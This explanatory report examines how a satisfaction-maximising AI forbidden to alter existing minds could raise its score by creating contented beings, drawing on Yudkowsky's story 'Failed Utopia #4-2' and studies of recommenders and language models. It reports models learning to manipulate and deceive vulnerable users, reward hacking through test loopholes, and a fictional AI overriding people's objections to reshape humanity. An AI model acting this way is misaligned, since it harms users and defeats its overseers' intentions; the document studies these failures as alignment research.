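# Creating new satisfied minds when an AI is forbidden to alter existing people

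## The ban on altering minds and the story that exposed its gap

An AI system told to make people happy could give them more of what they want, or it could change them so that they want what they already have. Most designers would forbid the second approach, at least in its cruder forms, such as drugs or brain surgery. The system could still create new beings, such as companions who suit the people already alive, contented beings whose happiness counts toward the total, or later generations raised to want whatever it provides. The problem is hypothetical, since no existing AI can manufacture a person, but it tests a common assumption about AI safety, that a powerful system will produce acceptable results as long as it leaves existing people's minds alone.

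In this report, an *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that most increase a given measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI, in which people define the objectives and the machine works out how to achieve them. He considers the model unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. The *satisfaction measure* is the quantity the optimiser is told to increase, such as how happy people are or how far they get what they want. A *guard clause* is a prohibition that designers add to the goal to exclude a bad way of reaching it. The *editing ban* is the guard clause that forbids altering the minds of existing people.

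### Why designers would forbid mind-editing first

The best-known example of a happiness goal gone wrong comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) recounts it, a machine with the goal "Make us happy" implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, because the result fits the words of the goal but defeats its purpose. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce their behaviour. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he conceded that his proposal had the same flaw, since such a system might alter humans so that they expressed more happiness.

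An optimiser has reason to alter people's minds because this is often easier than satisfying the desires they already have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman named Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly urging her to eat better. The policy that earns the most reward is therefore to ignore her original request and support her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the Alice who made the request might have been horrified.

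A second example quantifies the incentive. At each step a system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he rates each further exposure at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of R<sub>θt</sub> over all time steps *t*, where R<sub>θt</sub> is the rating that Bob gives in his state of mind at that step, θ<sub>t</sub>. The system's actions help to determine θ<sub>t</sub>, so it can raise the total by changing how Bob rates exposure. It loses 100 once and can gain 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues show that the best policy is always to influence him if the run lasts more than two steps.

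Bob's ratings are stipulated, but experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, similar to thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiments rewarded momentary approval, which is much narrower than happiness, and involved no real people. Still, the results suggest that an optimiser can easily find ways to manipulate the person who scores it.

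Real users' ratings may not offer much protection either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, found that users sometimes rate interactions favourably even when those interactions could disempower them. It also tested a standard preference model, the component that scores responses during training, on 360 synthetic prompts. The model sometimes scored a disempowering response higher than available alternatives that were not disempowering.

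A ban on altering minds is therefore a natural place to start, though some proposals limit influence rather than forbid it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends "bounded influence", which compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop along a reference path, such as one with minimal intervention. The rule caps both the total shift over a period and the largest shift in any single step. Setting both caps at zero would allow no departure from the reference path, which is close to a full ban on altering minds.

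Narrower bans tend to multiply. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI built to produce happiness that plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, and the AI turns to cocaine. After they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one, then paying humans to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily. The programmers penalise each plan. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to correct, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. A designer who knew this outcome might forbid the AI to alter minds instead of listing drugs, which is roughly what the designer does in the story that follows.

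### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published the short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" online on 21 January 2009. In it, Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless stone cell where gravity is too weak. His body is younger, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, is in the cell with him. She protests that she had nothing to do with what has happened, and when he says he is happily married, she tells him that he no longer is.

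A withered figure then appears and explains in a fable. A fool who was "very nearly wise" found a lamp containing an infant genie. He raised it and taught it what was known about happiness, including that unearned wealth drags people down, that hard work lifts them, and that love outlasts possessions. His one wish was for people to be happy, since he thought this wish contained all the others. The young genie innocently asked about other ways to make people happy, including drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside. So the fool built it to have no wish to lie, to arrange people's lives or, above all, to alter anybody's mind or personality. He gave it 107 precautions and believed he was being very careful. The genie then grew up over about three hours. The woman says plainly that the genie is a self-improving AI that somebody programmed badly.

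Many people would wish for much of what the AI has done. It has reversed Stephen's ageing. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence, and his body will repair any lesser injury. He can thrive on cake and cookies, and he lives in a temperate place where food is easy to gather. There is no industry, fast travel or long-distance communication, so he and his neighbours will have to rebuild technology.

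The last item concerns love. The AI tells Stephen that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but "not most happy," because what each sex desires is too different from what the other is. It has therefore moved all the men to one habitat and created partners for them, called the *verthandi*. It has sent all the women somewhere very far away, with created partners of their own. Stephen's wife Helen and his daughter Lisa are alive and well, but he will not see them for a long time. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

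Stephen asks the AI to die. It replies that roughly 89.8% of the human species has now made the same request and that the figure will soon reach 90%, when one of the 107 precautions will shut it down. Its changes to the world will remain. Then it vanishes, the door opens, and Stephen walks out onto Mars, under two small moons. Venus is a dim spark in the sky, and the story hints that Helen is there.

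Yudkowsky had explained the thinking behind the separation in a companion essay, *Interpersonal Entanglement*. He wrote that evolution did not optimise men and women to make each other happy, and he pictured the sexes retreating to artificial lovers on opposite sides of the galaxy. The lovers in the essay have no inner life, and he noted that creating sentient ones would raise a whole other class of objections. The story takes up the sentient case. The woman in the cell, born five minutes earlier, insists that she is conscious, flesh and blood, and a person.

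### How the AI keeps its rule

By its own account, the AI strictly obeys the editing ban. It has increased Stephen's capacity for pleasure as far as it could "without touching your mind". It also cites the ban as the reason for separating the sexes, because making men and women fit each other would have required changes to their minds, which it does not want to make. The ban therefore helps shape the plan. Since existing minds are off limits, the AI leaves Stephen's desires as they are, breaks up his marriage and builds somebody to match those desires.

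People's minds will still change. The AI predicts that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades it will take Stephen to acquire the means to reach her, and it is counting on Stephen to become happy with a life he now finds sickening. It causes these changes through surroundings and company, which the ban evidently does not cover. A limit like the one in *Constructive Alignment* might have covered them, if the reference path was one where Stephen and Helen stayed together.

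Other precautions seem to have held just as narrowly. Under one of them, the AI avoids calling itself an artificial intelligence because, it explains, Stephen would think he understood the term and would draw false conclusions. The woman uses the term instead, and the AI observes that it did not choose for her to do so. Evidently, a newly created person can do things that the rules forbid her creator to do. The precaution against arranging lives like flowers is harder to reconcile with the relocation of an entire species, and the story does not explain how the AI interprets it.

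The AI understands what people would have wanted. When Stephen protests, it replies that it can already predict every argument he will make. It also knows how humans would have wished to program it had they foreseen the consequences, and that they would not have chosen happiness plus 107 precautions. "I was not programmed to care," it adds. The list of prohibitions does not stop it from overriding Stephen's objection, because the fool had recognised that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between understanding and caring in a May 2024 note on an older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that he had never argued there that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values; the difficulty is getting it to want what people value.

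The story has obvious limits as evidence about real AI systems. Yudkowsky told readers that he did not think the scenario was probable, and many of them replied that its world sounded better than the present one. But the story does provide a counterexample by showing that a system can obey the editing ban, understand exactly why people wanted it, and still produce a world that nearly everyone rejects on sight.

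### Constraints on persons and constraints on outcomes

The editing ban is a *person-affecting constraint*, a limit on what a system may do to particular people. Checking whether a system complied means examining what it did to each member of the *protected group*, the people the constraint covers. This requires a date or rule that settles who belongs to the group.

An *outcome-based constraint* limits which states of the world may result, whoever lives in them. One example is a requirement that men and women still share a world at the end. That requirement would have ruled out the story's ending whether or not the AI had altered anyone's mind.

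The term *person-affecting constraint* resembles the name of a position in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. The *person-affecting view* holds, roughly, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. That view is about what makes outcomes better, whereas a person-affecting constraint restricts conduct and does not rank outcomes. Someone who believes that every additional happy person improves the world can therefore consistently support the editing ban. A person who holds the person-affecting view might oppose it because some edits would benefit the people who received them.

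### Three roles for new beings

Creation can raise a satisfaction measure by several routes, and Hibbard's formula helps to separate them. In its simplest form, his measure is an average:

M = (1/|D|) × Σ u<sub>d</sub>, summed over every person *d* in D

Here D is the set of people who count, |D| is their number, and u<sub>d</sub> is the value, between 0 and 1, that person *d* assigns to a possible future.

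New beings serve *as means* when their presence raises u<sub>d</sub> for people already in D, as a companion, a carer or an admiring audience could. The new beings' own contentment need not be counted in the sum.

New minds can raise the average value across D, the set of people being counted, if they join D and score highly. Suppose ten people each score 0.5. Adding ninety beings who each score 1 lifts the average to 0.95, although nothing has improved for the original ten. To prevent this, Hibbard fixes D as the set of humans alive when the system makes its decision, so that it has no motive to create new humans whose values are "more easily maximized". For a similar reason, he has people's present selves judge the future, which removes the reward for altering them.

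The extreme version of this role requires nothing resembling a person. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses Bostrom's idea of "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so an AI devoted to maximising pleasure would have reason to convert them, along with everything else, into hedonium. Arbital's heroin example rules out a milder version by assuming a definition of happiness narrow enough that the AI does not simply build the smallest brains that can feel it.

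New beings serve *as successors* when they replace members of D who die. The measure then rises because the population changes, even if no individual's mind does. Fixing D permanently would rule this out, but Hibbard thinks that would be a mistake, since people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve outdated values. He therefore wants the system to relearn human values periodically, and suggests that the current members of D decide by consensus who else belongs. An optimiser that scores each future generation by that generation's own satisfaction stands to gain from shaping later people, but Hibbard's system does not, because it makes each decision by the values of the people present at the time.

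In "Failed Utopia #4-2", the AI creates new beings as a means to others' happiness. It made the verthandi because men would be happier with them than with women. The verthandi might also count toward the AI's total, since the fool wished for "people" to be happy and the woman in the cell is arguably a person. But when the AI justifies what it has done, it speaks of the human species and never mentions the verthandi's happiness. Keeping the membership of D fixed would therefore not have prevented the separation. Hibbard's other safeguard might have, because Stephen as he was the day before would have been asked to judge this future and would have given it a very low score.

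## Why forbidding changes to existing minds leaves creation open

A person's satisfaction depends on what they want and what their life is like. A measure of a whole population's satisfaction also depends on who is in the population. An optimiser that must raise this measure can therefore change people's minds, their circumstances, or who is in the population. A ban on editing existing minds rules out only the first of these.

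Rewriting Hibbard's average in terms of satisfaction makes all three visible:

M = (1/|D|) × Σ s(m<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>), summed over every person *i* in D

Here s is a satisfaction score between 0 and 1, m<sub>i</sub> is the mind of person *i*, c<sub>i</sub> is that person's circumstances, and D is again the set of people who count. The ban fixes m<sub>i</sub> for everyone alive when it takes effect. It does not limit c<sub>i</sub>, who joins D, or what minds they have when they join. A newcomer has no earlier mind for the optimiser to alter, so building a being that wants only what is already plentiful is not an edit, even if an edit to an existing person would have produced the same mind.

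### What newcomers do to an average

Suppose that *n* existing people have an average satisfaction of A. An optimiser changes their circumstances, which shifts their satisfaction by *d* on average, and adds *k* newcomers whose average is B. The existing people now contribute n(A + d) to the sum and the newcomers contribute kB, so the new average is [n(A + d) + kB] / (n + k). Subtracting the old average A leaves:

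change in the average = [n × d + k × (B − A)] / (n + k)

The top line is the sum of two terms. The first, *n* × *d*, is the number of existing people times their mean change in satisfaction, and it includes whatever the optimiser does for them. The second is the number of newcomers times the difference between their mean satisfaction and the old average. This second term is positive whenever the newcomers are more satisfied on average than the existing people were, and it can be large even if *d* is zero.

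Suppose ten people average 0.5 and an optimiser has a target of 0.9. Better food, housing and company lift the ten to 0.6, and nothing else the optimiser can do for them helps. It then adds thirty newcomers who each score 1.0, which brings the average to 0.9. The total rise is [10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.5] / 40 = 0.4, of which 0.025 comes from the improvement in the ten people's lives and 0.375 from the newcomers.

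Rearranging the formula gives the number of newcomers needed to reach a target T, which is k = n(T − A − d) / (B − T). For the ten people and a target of 0.9, with newcomers at 1.0, it gives these figures:

| Average of the original ten afterwards | Newcomers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.0 | 90 |

Raising the ten original people's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.6 means the optimiser needs ten fewer newcomers. If creating ten contented newcomers takes fewer resources than making that improvement, an optimiser that minimises resource use will leave the original people as they were. The bottom row is worse, because the ten could lose all their satisfaction and ninety newcomers would still bring the average to 0.9. The optimiser doesn't need to alter anyone's mind directly in any of these cases.

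The ban also gives the optimiser a reason to keep creating minds indefinitely. Without it, an optimiser told to maximise the average could rewire the ten existing people to score 1.0 and would then have nothing left to gain. With the ban in place and the ten at 0.6, adding *k* newcomers who each score 1.0 makes the average 1 − 4/(10 + k). The average reaches 0.99 with 390 newcomers and 0.999 with 3,990, but it never reaches 1.0, so adding another newcomer always raises it.

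These results depend on using an average. If the optimiser maximises the total instead, the gain is n × d + k × B, and newcomers no longer have to be more satisfied than anyone else. Adding thirty newcomers at 0.1 to the original ten people would raise the total from 5 to 8 but lower the average from 0.5 to 0.2. An average has a different weakness because it also rises when dissatisfied people leave. If five of the ten score 0.1 and the other five score 0.9, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the first five leave. The experiments described below concern departures because losing website visitors is much easier than creating people.

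Designers could follow Hibbard and count only the original ten people, which makes the change in the average equal to *d*. But newcomers are also part of the original people's surroundings. If the optimiser creates companions who raise each of the ten to 0.95, it passes the target of 0.9 without counting any newcomers. Fixing the membership therefore stops the optimiser from raising the average by adding satisfied newcomers to the count, but not from creating newcomers who make the original people more satisfied. The designers cannot prevent this by freezing people's circumstances too, because they built the system to improve those circumstances.

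### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky calls this general pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid the plan a system ranks highest, the system moves to the best remaining plan, which may be very similar and just as bad. In his Arbital example, an AI switches from giving people heroin to giving them cocaine, and eventually alters their brains so that they make their own opiates.

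The entry describes each round of this process in symbols. On round *i* the AI has a utility function U<sub>i</sub>, which scores possible outcomes, and the best outcome it can attain is X<sub>i</sub>. The programmers dislike X<sub>i</sub>, so they add a penalty P<sub>i</sub> to U<sub>i</sub> to make a new function, U<sub>i+1</sub>. The AI then settles on X<sub>i</sub>\*, which looks acceptable. Later the AI becomes more capable and can attain more outcomes. The best of these under U<sub>i+1</sub> is X<sub>i+1</sub>, which resembles X<sub>i</sub> but differs just enough to avoid the penalty.

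In the last round of the example, X<sub>i</sub> is an advertising campaign for heroin, and P<sub>i</sub> is a penalty of 100 units of utility whenever an AI persuades people to use drugs. X<sub>i</sub>\* is a return to harmless chores, such as helping landladies take out the garbage, and X<sub>i+1</sub> is altering brains. The chores are misleading because they don't show the programmers what the AI will do when it has more options.

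Arbital lists three conditions under which designers should expect the problem to recur. One is that the AI chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can find a substitute when its preferred plan is blocked. Another is that the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes. Chemistry is rich in this sense, since a ban on one drug leaves many others that do much the same thing. Noughts and crosses is not, because a player forbidden to use the centre square has no other square that works almost like it, and anyone can check all nine.

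The remaining condition is that the designers have not given the AI a complete account of what they value. A chess program needs no growing list of forbidden moves because its programmers can state exactly which final positions count as wins, but people have no such statement for a good life. "Poisonous" is a single word, yet the set of molecules it covers is very complicated, and Yudkowsky thinks that "low-value" is even more complex. An instruction to make people happy, except in low-value ways, would work only if the AI already had the full concept of value, in which case the designers would not need the exception.

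A happiness optimiser under an editing ban meets all three conditions. The ten-person example meets the richness condition even though it has only three levers, because each lever covers an enormous range of actions in practice, so a designer could not simply forbid two of them. An optimiser forbidden to build contented beings could pay people to build them, or run a campaign to persuade people to want them, as the AI in the example did with heroin.

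Creating a new mind and editing an existing one serve the optimiser's goal in similar ways, though most people would see a large moral difference between adding a person and interfering with one who is already there. Both produce a mind whose wants match what the world provides, and designing a brain probably takes much the same skill as redesigning one. The argument requires only that the best remaining plan be one the designers would also have rejected, whether or not it resembles mind-editing.

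Yudkowsky proposes reversing the default, so that the AI could carry out only categories of plans that people have actively approved, instead of anything not on a list of prohibitions. Creating new minds would be off limits until somebody approved it. Such a system would also miss good plans that nobody had thought to approve, which is a drawback if it was built to find them.

### Christiano's reply and the evidence from patched rewards

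Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments under the Arbital entry. He agreed with nearly all of it but drew a different lesson. A system that maximises some quantity, with penalties added to rule out bad solutions, seemed to him "totally doomed", so he thought people were unlikely ever to build one. He argued that designers who want something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximise an explicitly defined quantity. He expected reasonable researchers to work on designs that might succeed or that fail for subtle reasons, and to avoid plainly unworkable ones.

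Yudkowsky answered that the disagreement might be about whether advanced AI systems will search a rich range of options for the one that maximizes something. He thought they would. Christiano's alternative was "approval agents", which take the actions their overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky suspected that these would also search for a maximum once somebody filled in the details.

If Christiano is right about what people will build, the happiness optimiser with an editing ban is only a useful warning. But some of today's training methods resemble the design he dismissed, because they optimise an explicit score and developers patch the results. Williams and Carroll tried two patches on the models that had learned to manipulate simulated users. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, while improving the models' results on safety tests. Using a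 second language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

A more recent experiment tests the idea of a blocked strategy almost directly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exit early, or tamper with a configuration file of the testing tool. After about 180 training steps, roughly 40% of one model's solutions were hacks, which passed the incomplete tests but failed a complete set.

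The researchers then made copies of the model and, without telling it, closed two of the three loopholes in each copy's tests. Sixty steps later, 49% to 61% of the copies' solutions used the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all their hacks. When Beigi and colleagues questioned them directly, the copies' answers showed growing insight into the open loophole 12 to 17 steps before its use rose. The experiment shows that training can quickly find a loophole that a patch misses. It cannot show how often real patches miss one, because the researchers built in the loopholes and deliberately left one open.

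Another branch of the same experiment supports Christiano. When Beigi and colleagues stopped patching and rewarded a copy for passing the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Correcting the objective worked after closing loopholes one at a time had failed. However, the model had kept what it had learned. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The correction also relied on complete tests, which somebody can write for programming but not for happiness.

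### An early experiment on changing the audience

No one can yet run an experiment in which an AI creates people. Recommender systems, which choose the articles, songs or videos a website shows each visitor, are a partial substitute because they can change both what users like and which people use the site. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separated these two effects in an early simulation.

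A recommender that tries to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making the people it serves easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing the minds of existing users or by changing the membership of its audience. For example, exposure to a fake news story makes people more likely to believe it, and so presumably more interested in similar stories. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory material may instead attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which changes the audience as a whole even if no reader's interests change.

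The simulated website had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrived, and the recommender chose an article for the top position. The user then clicked on something according to that type's interests. Two updates followed, where *x* is the user's type and *a* is the type of article at the top:

loyalty of type *x* rises by 0.03 × (interest of type *x* in *a*)

interest of type *x* in *a* rises by 0.003, after which the simulation rescales that type's interests

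Types with higher loyalty visited more often, so a type that the recommender served well would come back more, supply more training data and become even easier to serve. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and its instructions included nothing about loyalty or interests.

Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with population-based training, which in this experiment ran 20 learners side by side, each with its own copy of the website. Every ten steps, it replaced the least accurate fifth of the learners with copies of the most accurate fifth. Ordinary training corrects a learner's last prediction and doesn't reward it for making future users more predictable. But the periodic selection can favour a learner whose earlier recommendations have left it with users who are easy to predict, even though no learner is aiming at that result.

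The researchers ran 20 trials with each method, using matching random starting conditions. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and by more overall, and it changed the make-up of the audience faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. Recommenders from population-based training caused less change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy when that accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was above. This fits Yudkowsky's example, where harmful plans appear only once the system is good enough to find them.

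The word "hidden" in the title refers to incentives that exist but have no effect on a learner's behaviour. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simpler task, in which a learner had to predict two numbers that varied randomly around zero. The best guess for both was zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Learners under ordinary training almost never used this opportunity. Large populations of learners under population-based training often did, even though the measure of success was the same. If a system ignores a way to raise its score, its designer therefore cannot assume that it will still do so after the training method changes.

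Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them stays to benefit from the changes it has made. This worked well in the simple tasks. On the simulated website, it made no significant difference to the amount of change under population-based training, and without that training it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. The researchers suggested that the copies of the website had become different enough that the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

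The simulation is weak evidence about created beings. Its designers built changes in both users' interests and the makeup of the audience into the rules, so it could not show that either would arise on a real website. The results held only if the user types began about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests did. The recommender could only select among existing types of user, not create new ones. The experiment also did not test a ban on changing interests that left the audience free to change, which is the comparison most relevant to the editing ban.

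Two years later, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) used the same simulator to test something close to an editing ban. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, they removed the reward for changing users' interests. In one version, they scored each recommender as if users' interests had never changed, so it gained nothing by shifting them. They deliberately kept the reward for building loyalty, because they thought it was improper for the system to try to influence people's preferences but fine for it to earn loyalty through good service. Many designers of an editing ban would probably reason the same way.

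Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly, accuracy hardly suffered, and the audience changed at about the same rate as before. Protecting people's preferences therefore left the system as able as before to influence who was in its audience, but did not push it to do so more, as it might in the ten-person example. The simulator gave it little scope to do more, because a recommender there earns loyalty by showing people what they like, which these recommenders were already doing. Farquhar and colleagues had also removed an incentive without prohibiting anything, and some drift in interests remained. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always grow more interested in whatever they see.

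Their analysis also helps explain why context swapping had failed. Learners returned to the same copies of the website at regular intervals, which weakened the incentive to shape an audience but did not remove it, and the copies diverged in the meantime. In their own runs, context swapping slowed the drift in interests at first, but later made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift in the end.

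### Audiences that change while tastes stay fixed

Several later studies hold people's preferences constant from the start, so only the population's membership can change. In effect, they examine what happens to a population when a ban on editing preferences is perfectly enforced.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) borrow a method from evolutionary biology. They divide users into groups and assume that a group grows if a system's predictions are more accurate for it than for others, for instance because satisfied users invite their friends, and shrinks if they are less accurate. In the simplest case, the system is trained once and never updated. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another, and the groups begin at equal size. Average accuracy starts at 75% and climbs towards 90% as the better-served group's share grows, though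 the system has not improved and no user has changed. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that in their model, when the system is never updated, average accuracy never ends lower than it began, and in the long run only the group the system serves best survives.

Retraining the system on its current users does not prevent this if the retrained system is always the most accurate one possible. Every stable outcome still contains a single group. Mixed populations can exist in balance, but the slightest disturbance tips them towards one group or another. Saig and Rosenfeld show that imperfect learning methods, which are more realistic, can make a mixed population stable, and they give an example with a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The proofs describe only where the process ends, which may take a very long time to reach. They also assume that people belong to separate groups and that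 nothing outside the system affects who stays.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a model that comes closer to creation because people arrive as well as leave. A platform has 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Each member of Group 1 has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation. Members of Group 2 are slightly more interested in the content, and each has a 50% chance. Users who receive no recommendation leave, and newcomers immediately replace them. Newcomers tend to resemble the people already there, so the chance that one belongs to Group 1 equals Group 1's current share of users.

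In a round where every user faces the decision once, about 297 members of Group 1 and 253 members of Group 2 leave on average. The 550 newcomers divide in roughly the old proportions, 272 to 278, so Group 1 ends the round with about 470 members. The next round starts from that lower share, and eventually Group 1 may be only a small fraction of the platform. Meanwhile, the proportion of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50%, which would look like better service to anyone who watched only the average. De Pasquale and colleagues model changes in users' opinions separately, so this result does not depend on altering anyone's mind.

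*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with a majority of users who like popular material and a minority with niche tastes. Each class visits more often when the system classifies its members correctly and less often otherwise, while tastes stay fixed. The recommender learns quickly and users change their habits slowly. Under these assumptions, the system can never lose both classes. But if the classes look similar enough to the system that fitting one makes it misjudge the other, the niche users tend to drift away once the majority exceeds a critical size. The paper also identifies conditions under which both classes stay.

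They then fitted the model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. Users with niche preferences had left in disproportionate numbers, in line with the model's predictions. This suggests that audience drift also occurs outside simulations, although the test used only partly real data. Listeners also leave music services for many reasons, so the pattern could have other causes.

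Chat assistants could in principle change their user base in the same way, but Williams and Carroll's assistants could not, because the simulated users had no way to leave or bring in friends. The models could raise their ratings only through what happened in the conversations. A commercial assistant that loses users who dislike its answers could also raise its average rating by becoming the kind of assistant that only easily pleased people keep using.

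In these models of audience change, the systems make predictions, people come and go, and average satisfaction rises as a side effect. An optimiser with the skills of the AI in Yudkowsky's story could raise the average deliberately by creating satisfied people. Departures alone can raise a platform's average only as high as the satisfaction of its most satisfied users. In the group of ten whose scores were 0.1 and 0.9, that limit is 0.9. Creating people has no such limit, because the optimiser decides how easily the newcomers are satisfied. But it is far harder than letting users leave, and the recommender studies cannot show when the result would justify the effort.

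The same studies suggest ways to stop the drift by acting on the composition of the audience. Shashidhar and colleagues recommend balancing accuracy between the two classes, which reduced the bias in their tests. Saig and Rosenfeld propose training the system as if a group that has grown too large were too small by a corresponding amount. If the goal is an even split and one group has grown to 60%, the system trains as though that group made up 40%, and the resulting errors push the population back towards balance. They tested this in a simulation where one group's data was ordinary photographs and the other's was mirror images. Without the correction, one group took over and accuracy settled at 92.6%. With it, both groups survived and accuracy was slightly higher, at 93.5%. The method requires somebody to choose the right mixture in advance. An even split is an easy choice for two groups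 of photographs, but it is much less clear what proportion of a future population should be beings made to be content.

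## Companions made to fit existing people

An optimiser that may not edit a person can still change who that person spends time with. If nobody alive suits them perfectly, it can create someone who does, in order to satisfy them.

### How an optimiser would choose a companion

The optimiser first works out what a person wants in a companion, including wants the person could not put into words. It then searches possible minds for the one whose company would best satisfy those wants, creates that mind with a body to match, and introduces it to the person. If the search went well, the person's satisfaction rises.

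The search uses the earlier satisfaction score for a person with mind m<sub>i</sub> and circumstances c<sub>i</sub>. For each candidate *x* in the set X of minds it could build, the optimiser computes

s(m<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub> with *x* added)

and picks the candidate with the highest result. It holds m<sub>i</sub> fixed throughout, so no candidate breaks the ban. If X includes minds like those of all living people, the best candidate in X can never score lower than the best living partner. A reader of *Interpersonal Entanglement*, the essay in which Yudkowsky explained the story's separation of the sexes, made this point in the comments. Human minds are a tiny part of the space, he wrote, and the best partner for a human might lie outside it, beyond the reach of small alterations to any existing person. He thought that insisting on human partners might therefore cost a staggering amount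 in quality of life, though he admitted he did not know.

Making companions also ends the competition for them. Suppose three men would each score 0.9 with Anna and 0.6 with either of two other women. Only one of them can marry Anna, so the men average 0.7 however the optimiser pairs them, and Anna may not want to marry any of them. If the optimiser instead builds each man a companion with whom he scores 0.95, the average is 0.95.

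The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" gave up on human couples because it could not reconcile their desires without editing people, and Yudkowsky's essay gives an evolutionary explanation for the conflict. A woman must invest nine months in a baby, and usually much more, while a man might invest only a few minutes. Many men do invest heavily, but they cannot be certain that a child is theirs. Yudkowsky argued that these conflicts of interest shaped human attractions and left men's and women's desires mismatched, for example in how often they want intercourse.

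His evidence was thin. He guessed that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones, and he thought a quick web search confirmed it. One reader pointed out that social pressure pushes people from same-sex relationships into heterosexual ones, so the same-sex couples that form may have been keener on each other from the start.

Even if the mismatch is real, the AI has no obvious reason to stop at separating the sexes. Another reader of the essay thought the general danger was "an echo chamber for every mind". People also differ in politics, religion and taste in food, so an optimiser that applied the same reasoning to those differences would surround each person with made-to-order friends, neighbours and colleagues too.

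Another objection is that a couple's shared history has value. A reader of the story suggested that there is a limit to how good a relationship can get, that someone might reach it with any of several partners, and that an existing relationship often improves with time. A relationship with a slightly better match might then never catch up with the existing one. On this view, an optimiser that compared partners only by how well they fit would break up marriages it should have left alone, while a more careful one that also counted the shared years might leave Stephen with Helen. The AI in the story evidently believes it has taken this into account, since it tells Stephen that even true love does not make people most happy.

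The search rules out companions who don't care about others, since most people want a partner who does. When the woman in the cell insists that she would never have done this to anyone, the AI agrees and adds that she could hardly complement a human otherwise. The AI therefore had to create someone who shares Stephen's objections, though it disregards them itself.

### Yudkowsky's objection and his preferred remedy

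*Interpersonal Entanglement* begins with a remark from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would vastly improve most people's standard of living. Yudkowsky half seriously proposed dropping any plan for the future that sounds less fun than the volcano lair, which he thought would rule out a surprising number of plans. But he objected to the catgirls, by which he meant romantic partners with no inner life.

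Yudkowsky argued that romance is perhaps the most complicated thing people do. It has elements of being kind to friends, negotiating with allies and outsmarting enemies, and sympathy ties each partner's feelings to the other's. If people could get the same pleasure from something without a mind, he reasoned, they would have less reason to get involved with each other, and their most complex kind of fun would become simpler. He feared that human existence could collapse into "sterile simplicity" if it lost even one major value.

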